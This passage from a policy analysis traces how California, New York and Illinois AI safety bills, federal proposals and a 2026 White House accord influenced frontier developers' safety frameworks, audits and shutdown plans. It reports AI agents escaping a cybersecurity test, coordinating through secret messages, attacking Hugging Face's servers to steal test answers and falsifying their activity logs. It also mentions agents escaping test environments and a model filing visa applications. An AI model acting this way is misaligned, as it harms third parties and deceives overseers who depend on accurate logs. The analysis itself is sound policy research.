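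In 2025 OpenAI made a different version of the argument, telling Newsom that California should treat any company that followed certain federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. A company would then have more reason to keep those outside commitments than an ordinary promise, because it could lose its legal protection by abandoning them. It could also choose a framework with weaker requirements than the state's.

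### Bills to block state laws

The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would have removed much of the reason to prepare for bills like SB 53. If developers were adopting safety practices largely because they expected such laws, some might have slowed that work while the moratorium was pending, between May and early July 2025. No developer is known to have dropped a safety practice in that time. This is weak evidence, though, because the period was short, the moratorium might not have passed, and a company would have had little to gain by dropping practices before the vote.

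Anthropic, whose chief executive had opposed the moratorium, published a plan for transparency rules on 7 July, within a week of the Senate vote. The California committee then adopted the plan's $100 million revenue threshold for SB 53, and the final law raised it to $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Anthropic had again influenced a bill, but did not announce any change to how it tested its models.

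In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order in another attempt to override state AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. Developers still prepared for California's law, as xAI's new framework and OpenAI's revised whistleblowing policy show. The theory predicts such preparation when a law is about to take effect, and the companies still had to comply because an executive order cannot repeal a state law. A serious preemption bill in Congress might have affected them more.

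By 2026, supporters of preemption were offering more in exchange. The June House draft would have overridden state laws for only three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September, Senate negotiators were considering a bill that would override state laws but also require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The bill would have let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged the decision in federal court.

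The negotiators, Senate majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not agreed on how much power the government should have. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. Cruz had cancelled one committee session to concentrate on child safety. By early December, Congress had not passed a general override of state AI laws.

Such a bill would remove a developer's need to prepare for dozens of possible state laws but give it a strong reason to prepare for federal testing. If both effects are real, they could partly cancel out. No developer has publicly linked a change in its safety work to these negotiations.

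### Political spending

Companies and investors have also put money into elections, mostly through super-PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but cannot donate directly to candidates. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The San Francisco Public Press reported that Meta launched its own super-PAC to resist regulation. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

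These sums show how much the donors care about future laws, but not whether the money changed any particular bill. The letters are better evidence on that point, because a reader can match a request to an amendment.

Political spending could weaken a pending bill's effect on safety practices. If a donation and a safety practice would reduce the bill's chances of passing equally, they are worth the same to a company, and the donation may be cheaper. By making the bill less likely to pass, the donation also gives the company less reason to prepare for it.

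In 1993, the drug companies with the most patent protection seem to have favoured donations over price pledges. AI developers have not followed this pattern as clearly. Meta both published its first safety framework in February 2025 and launched its super-PAC later that year. Anthropic has spent money supporting regulation, which would make preparation more valuable for both Anthropic and its rivals.

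## Regulatory signals: what a vetoed bill told developers about the next law

Developers could still learn from SB 1047 after Governor Newsom vetoed it. A regulatory signal is information from a bill, veto or hearing about what future law will require. A legislative threat pressures companies to change, while a signal only helps them predict the law. A signal can also lead companies to do less if a bill's defeat suggests that a requirement will not return.

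A governor's reasons for a veto can make one requirement look more likely to become law and another less likely. Suppose Halden, the fictional developer, could save $10 million on each of two possible rules by preparing early, one requiring published safety plans and the other detailed test records. If Halden gives each rule a 40% chance, preparing for either is worth up to $4 million. Then a governor vetoes a bill containing both, but praises the safety plans and calls the record-keeping excessive. If Halden now puts the chances at 80% and 10%, preparing is worth up to $8 million for the plans and only $1 million for the records.

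### The veto message

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Senator Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and called for clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. A developer could reasonably conclude that a later law would still require some kind of safety framework.

The veto message gave less guidance on who would have that duty. Newsom thought that leaving out smaller models, as SB 1047 did, could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting. He said the next law should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

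Taken literally, Newsom's objections to SB 1047 pointed to a law about how people use AI. The blogger thezvi argued in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that nobody could enforce such restrictions on users or on the systems themselves, so the rules had to apply to development. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, does apply to developers of large models, and it kept SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A company that treated Newsom's main objection as a forecast would have correctly expected safety protocols but misjudged which models the law would cover.

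### The working group

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to advise on a new approach. Its members included Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher who had opposed SB 1047. The group released a draft report in March 2025. It released the final version on 17 June, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025).

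The group recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and third-party assessments. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted the irony that these recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed, although the group did not seriously discuss legal liability. The group also warned that "transparency alone is insufficient", using the tobacco industry as an example, in a passage quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025).

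The group also supplied some of the evidence Newsom had asked for. It wrote that, between the draft and the final report, evidence had grown that AI models could help novices with weapons and that developers might lose control of the models. Senator Wiener's office quoted this passage when presenting SB 53, and the legislature cited the report in the law's findings, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). By the summer of 2025, developers therefore had a much clearer signal than the veto message had given.

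The veto message alone probably had little effect. In its response to the draft report, Anthropic said that many of the recommendations already reflected industry practice. But it pointed out that no law required companies to have a safety policy, describe it publicly or document their tests, "and therefore not all companies do". Newsom had said almost six months earlier that safety protocols must be adopted.

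### What survived in SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The comparison below draws on the texts of both bills, analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties limited to developers that have over $500 million in yearly revenue | Computing threshold kept |
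| Published safety plan | Due before training, and specific enough for outsiders to check compliance | Due from large developers, which choose their own standards | Weakened |
| Dangerous releases | Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | Dropped |
| Test results | Records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Public summary with each new model | More public but less detailed |
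| Incident reports | Incidents that raised the risk of critical harm | Mostly incidents that caused death or injury | Weakened |
| Whistleblowers | Employees generally, with an internal channel open to contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | Weakened |
| Outside audits and shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, then 30% | $1 million per violation | Much lower, but no harm needed |
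| Models used inside the company | No separate reports | Confidential risk summaries for the state, normally every three months | Added |

The maximum fine for a first violation involving a model trained with $200 million of computing power fell from $20 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. But SB 53 is stricter about ordinary paperwork and broken promises, because it lets the state fine a large developer for failing to publish or follow its framework even if nobody gets hurt, which SB 1047 did not.

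The veto does not explain all the weakening. In July 2025 the bill still required outside audits from 2030 and public reports on the risks of models used internally. The committee lists both among the provisions that legislators removed or cut back by September to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also reduced the maximum fine from $10 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. They strengthened the bill in one respect, by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50.

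New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process in less time. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047 than the signed law is. Future of Privacy Forum reports that it would have banned the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It applied to developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power. The signed law mainly requires developers to disclose basic precautions, according to CSIS, and makes outside evaluation optional.

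### Developers' practice before SB 53 applied

All five leading American developers revised their safety frameworks in the months before Newsom signed SB 53. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the versions then in use. OpenAI's dated from April 2025, Anthropic's from May, Meta's from July and xAI's from August. Google DeepMind published its version on 22 September, a week before the signing.

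These dates are consistent with developers responding to the working group and the new bill, but the EU's code of practice explains them equally well. Transformer reported that most frontier developers, though not Meta, had already signed the code, which required them to have safety frameworks. Companies also revise their frameworks as their models improve. Anthropic issued a new version of its framework on 15 October 2024, about two weeks after the veto, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic evidently did not see the defeat of SB 1047 as a reason to stop this work, although it had probably written most of that version beforehand.

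Incident reporting is a better test because it was less common in the industry's existing policies. SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all required it, so developers had plenty of notice. Yet Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. The company said only that it aimed to inform the authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. It may have had unpublished procedures, but neither the vetoed SB 1047 nor the signed SB 53 had yet led it to publish any.

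The law's passage was fairly predictable. In early September, Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047 who had recently advised the White House on AI, told Transformer he was roughly 75% confident Newsom would sign the bill by the end of the month. But developers had three months after the signing to write a framework, so, as with SB 1047, they had little reason to publish one early.

Some developers were also unsure whether the law would cover them immediately. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts thought that only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded the computing threshold when Newsom signed the law. Carnegie expected other major developers to cross it soon.

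### The compliance frameworks

Comparing the companies' earlier frameworks with the ones they issued for the new law gives a rough measure of how much enactment adds to the effect of a regulatory signal. xAI is the clearest case because its two versions are only four months apart.

In August, xAI (2025) still used the definition of catastrophe from its February draft. In December, xAI adopted SB 53's definition, named the technical standards it consulted and described how it protected model weights. It also assigned particular staff to watch for critical incidents and said it would review catastrophic risks before using a model extensively inside the company. SB 53 requires a framework to address each of these subjects.

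Most of the remaining text is the same. One sentence in the December version contains a footnote and page number from the August version, apparently copied by mistake. More importantly, xAI kept the same tests and the same limits. It would release a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on a test of lying under pressure. The law changed xAI's definitions and the procedures it described, but apparently not how safe a model had to be.

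Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, as well as the security of model weights and the company's response to incidents. Anthropic said much of the framework reflected "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". The company's older Responsible Scaling Policy would continue on a voluntary basis and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

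OpenAI (2026) released its counterpart, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The company may have relied on its existing Preparedness Framework in the meantime. OpenAI presents the new framework as meeting the "baseline legal requirements" of laws including SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. It commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year and publishing any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Both commitments match SB 53. The framework also describes how staff identify and investigate safety incidents and decide whether they must report them to a government.

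| Company | Framework in autumn 2025 | Later framework | Notable additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | A separate document for legal duties |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Incident reporting process and yearly review |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Updated framework | Manipulation, misalignment and internal use |
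| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | Fuller framework by mid-2026 | More detail on identifying risks, and loss of control |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Frontier AI Framework, December 2025 | SB 53's definition of catastrophe and new procedures |

The entries for Google and Meta draw on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to early June. Some of Google's additions may predate the signing of SB 53, since version 3.0 came out before it. The concern with manipulation also suggests European influence, because manipulation is one of the systemic risks in the EU's code but not one of the catastrophic risks in SB 53. OpenAI's new framework includes manipulation too.

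The experts found that the five American developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. The grades for frameworks ranged from B- for Anthropic to D for xAI, whose thresholds were not tied to release decisions.

Four of the companies, all except xAI, had also weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. SB 53 did not prevent this because it requires companies to describe and follow their safeguards but does not say when they must pause. Anthropic revised its voluntary policy in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. Keeping that policy separate from the compliance framework SB 53 requires may have made it easier to change. The law's duty to publish a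 justification applies to that framework, though its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is broader.

### Law and practice copied each other

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, saying the bill "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". CSIS similarly found that the state bills that became law "mirror industrial practice". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored companies' policies against 65 criteria, also notes that legislation uses those policies "as a source and point of reference".

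Cause and effect are hard to separate because developers' first safety frameworks came before SB 1047, and developers kept revising them while Anthropic helped to shape the bills. A close match between SB 53 and a developer's framework could mean that the company based its framework on the bill, that the bill was based on the framework, or that both drew on the same advice. Bills close to existing practice are also easier to pass, because companies have less reason to fight them. The bills that become law would therefore match what companies do even if no law had changed a company's behaviour.

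Suppose a new law requires eight practices and Halden already follows six. Comparing its practices before and after the law would show two added. If Halden had adopted two of the original six because of a vetoed bill, the bill and the law together account for four. If Halden would have adopted the last two for European regulators anyway, enactment added nothing. The comparison can therefore understate or overstate the effect of legislation.

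It would also miss any practice that a law stopped Halden from dropping. Preventing such reversals was Anthropic's main argument for SB 53, which required little that was new. Without the bill, Anthropic warned, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The later retreat from pause pledges suggests the worry was justified, at least for promises that the law left voluntary. Developers have kept their published frameworks, but it is unclear whether they would have withdrawn them without a law.

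The influence continued after enactment. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) called for a national framework that builds on the "emerging consensus" in state frontier safety laws. Two years earlier, OpenAI had argued that states should leave the subject to the federal government.

### The intrusions that California's law missed

An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 tested what had been lost between SB 1047 and SB 53. During an internal cybersecurity test, the company's agents, AI systems that pursue a goal without step-by-step supervision, exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that around 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages. About 700 joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, apparently to steal the answers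 to the test. Some agents falsified parts of their own activity logs.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August, its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, said the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later said that SB 53 was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

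Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He wrote the bill and was running for Congress when he said so, but he has a good case based on its text. The bill would have required developers to report any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including through a critical failure of their controls, even if nobody was hurt. Agents escaping from a test and attacking another company look like such a failure. But OpenAI could have replied that stealing test answers did not raise the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage, so it is not certain that the company would have had to report the attack.

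Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which seems closer to what happened. But the enacted text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the deception to show a materially increased catastrophic risk and excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI's test measured hacking skill, so the exclusion may not have applied. The risk requirement would have been harder to meet.

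Part of this gap comes from amendments made to SB 53 in the summer of 2025, so the veto does not explain all of it. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed that July covered a loss of control that damaged property, and its deception clause did not mention increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that this version did not apply.

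The public learned about the attack because OpenAI disclosed it and let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate, within limits the company set. The researchers could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to report the attack to the state, though that report might not have answered those questions either.

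Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Newsom's office answered criticism of his SB 1047 veto by saying that he had signed SB 53 and that its authors designed it to be updated as threats changed. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, have since called for California to strengthen the law that replaced it.

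## Outside audits and shutdown switches: two requirements followed from bill to practice

SB 1047 would have required developers to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut their models down. SB 53 dropped both requirements. Illinois later made outside checks mandatory, in 2026, and six large companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors. But the shutdown requirement disappeared from state bills for two years, and no developer seems to have adopted a shutdown mechanism because of a bill. The veto of SB 1047 can't explain this difference, because it blocked both requirements.

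### The audit requirement after the veto

SB 1047's yearly audit would have checked compliance, so the auditor would not have had to test the model for dangerous abilities. According to the California Legislature's summary, the developer would have had to keep the full report while the model was available and for five years afterwards. The Attorney General could have asked to see it at any time.

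Legislators then tried twice to pass a similar requirement and failed. CSIS found that SB 53 began without an audit requirement, gained one in July 2025 and lost it before the final vote. The July version's first audits were not due until 2030, so even a developer that expected it to pass had no reason to hurry. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation but met fierce opposition, and the signed law leaves the choice to developers. Under both laws, a developer only has to disclose whether it used outside evaluators.

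Illinois went further with SB 315, which makes outside audits compulsory, a requirement that California had removed. Much of the rest of the law resembles SB 53. It has the same 15-day limit for most incident reports, the same 24-hour limit when someone is in imminent danger, and the same threshold of 50 deaths for a catastrophe.

This case fits poorly with CSIS's general finding that only modest bills close to industry practice become law. Most developers' safety frameworks mentioned outside oversight only in general terms, so a binding duty went considerably further.

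The failed bills may have helped Illinois by giving its legislators a requirement that others had already drafted and debated. CSIS reports that important state lawmakers coordinated their work and that many of the same campaign groups were involved in several states. But the legislators could also have taken the idea from the EU's code of practice, which calls for outside evaluation unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable experts.

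Some of the same people worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who had supported SB 1047, began chairing the code's working group on technical risk mitigation shortly after the veto. He argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". The idea of outside audits may have survived because its supporters kept proposing it, regardless of what happened to any one bill.

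| Proposal | Outside audit or evaluation | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Yearly compliance audit from 2026 | Developer must be able to shut down the copies it controls |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | Required from 2030 | None |
| SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Optional | None |
| RAISE Act, first version | Required | None |
| RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Optional | None |
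| Illinois SB 315, enacted in 2026 | Required | None |
| Michigan HB 4668, pending in June 2026 | Required | None |
| California agencies' proposals, November 2026 | Required during training, development and use | Company protocols and a state power to order a shutdown |

CSIS treats compliance audits and model tests as one requirement, which makes the bills look more alike than they are. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its testing policy without knowing whether the tests were any good.

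### Newsom's change of mind

On 18 September 2026, almost two years after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety law by 16 November. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that he wanted advice on requiring external safety evaluators at AI companies and independent checks of their safety frameworks. He also asked how the state could require a "kill switch" and make companies report more incidents in which they lost control of an AI system.

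Kuang attributed the change to public alarm. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' systems, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the technology could kill everyone. Legislators had left a shutdown switch out of the major bills for two years, and the idea returned within weeks of a crisis, so Newsom's reversal is poor evidence that support for it had been growing since the veto.

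The agencies' report came out on 18 November. As summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it went beyond SB 1047 in several ways. The state would set baseline safety standards, whereas SB 1047 let each developer write its own protocol. Independent experts would test models throughout their training, development and use. Developers would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

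The agencies also wanted the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, but they did not want to use it immediately. *Newsom*, a campaign page by AI Special Session, quotes the report's advice against an immediate cap and urges legislators to impose one anyway.

California had already done some of the groundwork for audits in two recently signed laws, and Newsom's order directed agencies to speed up work on them. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Both laws help create a supply of qualified auditors, and a requirement to hire one would be much easier to defend once that supply exists.

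No special session had followed by early December. In late November, Newsom said he would love to call one but added, "I need a partner" (Focal News, *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety*, 2026). Legislative leaders had not publicly agreed to take part. On 1 December, Newsom announced that he would instead issue another executive order the following week so that state agencies could start preparing for AI laws the legislature had not yet passed (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026).

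By then, according to Newsom, four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, but a new legislature was due to take office on 7 December and his own term was nearly over. Wolffe thought Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, was more likely to call any special session. Becerra had promised in November to put independent verification and "real shutdown authority" into law. This is a much stronger signal to developers than Newsom's veto message was, because the outgoing and incoming governors both support the two requirements and legislators have already started drafting them.

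### Two Senate bills that stalled

Senator Warner's AI Safety Board bill, which he tried to pass in late September, would have given a new federal board access to a model 45 days before release, so that government experts could examine it while there was still time to delay it. The bill would also have set deadlines for companies to report safety incidents.

The federal government already had a weaker, voluntary version of this. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which companies could give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. The review period was 30 days, and the government had no authority to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Warner's version was compulsory, which mattered more than its extra 15 days. A company can skip a voluntary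 review when a rival is about to launch a better model, which is also when it may be tempted to rush its own tests.

By June, most of the leading developers had already agreed to testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so Warner's bill can't explain why companies began to accept government tests. CSIS traces the White House's growing interest to April, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software flaws on its own. The administration then considered a mandatory review but chose the voluntary one. If a threat influenced the new agreements, it was probably the threat of an executive order.

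When Senator Cruz blocked Warner's request for unanimous consent on 29 September, he pointed to the bipartisan bill he was negotiating. But that same morning, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that those talks had stalled. Cruz told them that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". He and Senator Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the November election.

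Less than three weeks earlier, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) had still described it as the Senate's most likely route to AI safety legislation that year. Under the terms negotiators discussed in September, the commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). The main dispute, according to Stan, was over who would run the safety tests. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

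### The White House accord

On the evening of the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump published a one-page voluntary accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls worked, and a board committee to consider reports from internal and external auditors.

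Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contained no legal penalties. It suggested that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. That could be read as a mild threat, although Trump promised the same day never to stifle the technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

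The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies and the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that oversees the accord, agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
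| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a target only) | 31 January 2027 |

The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor did not start for months. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because companies are due to hire someone to assess their controls a month before they need minimum standards for them. That may be sensible if the auditor helps to set the standards, but the auditor would then be less independent when judging them.

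### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Two signatories gave outsiders unusually close access before the task force set its deadlines. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

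Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The METR staff have similar access but less authority. A bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't send the examiner away. METR depends on Anthropic's continued consent and can't make the company fix what it finds.

In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and separately said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so readers couldn't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

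OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Having several assessors makes it less likely that all of them will miss the same problem, but if their scopes are narrow, a serious problem can fall outside all of them. OpenAI had set similar limits on the scope of METR and Redwood Research's investigation in the summer into its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

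| Question | SB 1047 | White House accord | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do outsiders check? | Compliance with the law | Whether internal controls work | Broad access for six METR staff | Subjects agreed with each assessor |
| How often? | Every year | No date for finishing | Continuing access | First phase under way |
| Who gets the findings? | The public, with redactions, and the Attorney General in full on request | A board committee | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions |
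| What can the company hold back? | Redacted passages, but not from the Attorney General | No public right to the report in the announced terms | Narrow redactions, but no veto | Confidential information, and it can request delays |
| What if the company stops? | The state could go to court | No legal penalty in the accord | Mainly damage to its reputation | Mainly damage to its reputation |

In some respects these arrangements are more demanding than SB 1047. An auditor who visits once a year to check compliance would probably learn less about a company than six people who work there with staff-like access. METR could also examine the automation of AI research, which the bill's audit was not designed to cover.

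The largest difference is who can see the redacted passages. SB 1047 would have entitled the Attorney General to read the full audit report, so the company could not have hidden an embarrassing finding from the state by calling it confidential. Under a voluntary arrangement, officials depend on the company's cooperation unless some other law entitles them to the information. Warner's bill would have gone further by having government experts examine the model themselves.

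### Why the companies let auditors in

The intrusions by AI agents best explain the timing, because they came first and prompted officials to act. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the White House task force took its first action because a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force then told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

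The incidents also gave the companies their own reasons to invite outside scrutiny. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that many people building AI believed it could kill everyone by 2030, the company's own assurances were unlikely to calm the public. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September after industry leaders called for slower development. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Basu reported that its draft prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company in that position has a strong commercial reason to show investors that someone independent is checking its work.

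The case that the pending federal bills prompted the accord is weaker. Companies must have negotiated it before 29 September, so Cruz's objection that day did not prompt it. They may have been trying to forestall the Cruz and Klobuchar bill, which still looked viable in early September. As that explanation predicts, the accord was public and joint and required little of the companies, and the White House solved the problem of who should go first. But by the time they signed, both Senate bills were stuck and the president had promised not to restrict the companies. If federal legislation was their main reason for signing, they made concessions for very little gain.

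California was a more credible threat. Newsom had issued his order eleven days before the accord, and he could call a special session. But a promise to Trump was unlikely to win over a Democratic governor who was attacking Trump's reliance on self-regulation, and the accord did not slow California down.

The Illinois law probably mattered because it made the promise cheaper. Suppose an audit costs Halden, the fictional developer, $5 million, and a state law will require one every year from 2028. Without the law, promising the White House yearly audits from 2027 to 2031 would cost Halden $25 million. With the law, Halden would have to spend $20 million of that anyway, so the promise would add only $5 million. This works only if one audit can satisfy both the law and the promise, but it may help explain why companies that had resisted compulsory audits in several states were willing to promise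 them to the White House.

Earlier plans also played some part. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. All of the signatories except xAI had promised the Biden White House in 2023 to let independent experts test their systems, and METR had been advising developers since that year. Anthropic's arrangement came only sixteen days after the accord, so the two organisations had probably started discussing staff-like access for six people before it was signed.

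The accord's drafters seem to have borrowed more from accounting than from any AI bill. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee, all standard parts of American rules on company accounts. Congress tightened those rules in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, and Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces them. The accord's audit checks whether a company's own controls work, while SB 1047 would have required an audit of whether the developer obeyed a safety law.

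On balance, companies acted in the autumn of 2026 because of the incidents and the pressure that followed, and the Illinois law may have made an audit easy to offer. Two years of failed bills had made outside audits a familiar demand. That could have influenced what officials and companies thought of proposing, but nobody involved has publicly said so.

### Evidence that could settle the question

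The most useful documents would be drafts of the contracts with METR and the other assessors. If Anthropic started negotiating before the summer's intrusions became public, the alarm that followed can't have been its original reason for negotiating. If the contracts mention Illinois or use its law's definitions, the companies were probably preparing to comply. Board minutes from September could show whether directors were discussing a Senate bill, the share sale or the White House.

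Comparing companies would also help show why they hire auditors. Microsoft and Amazon publish safety frameworks but did not sign the accord, while Nvidia signed it and is mainly a chipmaker. If Microsoft and Amazon hire similar auditors by the end of January, the accord is unlikely to be the main cause. If only the six signatories do, White House pressure is a better explanation than state law, provided the Illinois law also covers Microsoft and Amazon.

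The pending federal bills lapse on 3 January. Audits have to be paid for every year, so companies that were only trying to head off those bills would then have a reason to cut back. In Illinois, though, companies may continue the audits simply because the law requires them. Practices that go beyond any legal duty, such as METR's right to publish without Anthropic's approval, are better evidence of a company's motives. If Anthropic keeps that right after public attention has moved on and the share sale is over, it probably values outside scrutiny for its own sake.

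### The shutdown switch

CSIS describes the shutdown requirement as one of SB 1047's most controversial provisions. None of the later bills CSIS examined in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan included one. European legislators never seriously considered a compulsory shutdown power when they negotiated the AI Act. So developers had little reason to expect such a law between the veto in September 2024 and Newsom's order in September 2026. The theory of anticipatory compliance predicts that they would do nothing to prepare for one, and public evidence suggests they did very little.

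The only possible exception is the shutdown clause in xAI's draft framework of February 2025. This exception is unconvincing because xAI never implemented the draft, and the clause may have come from an adviser xAI shared with the bill's supporters.

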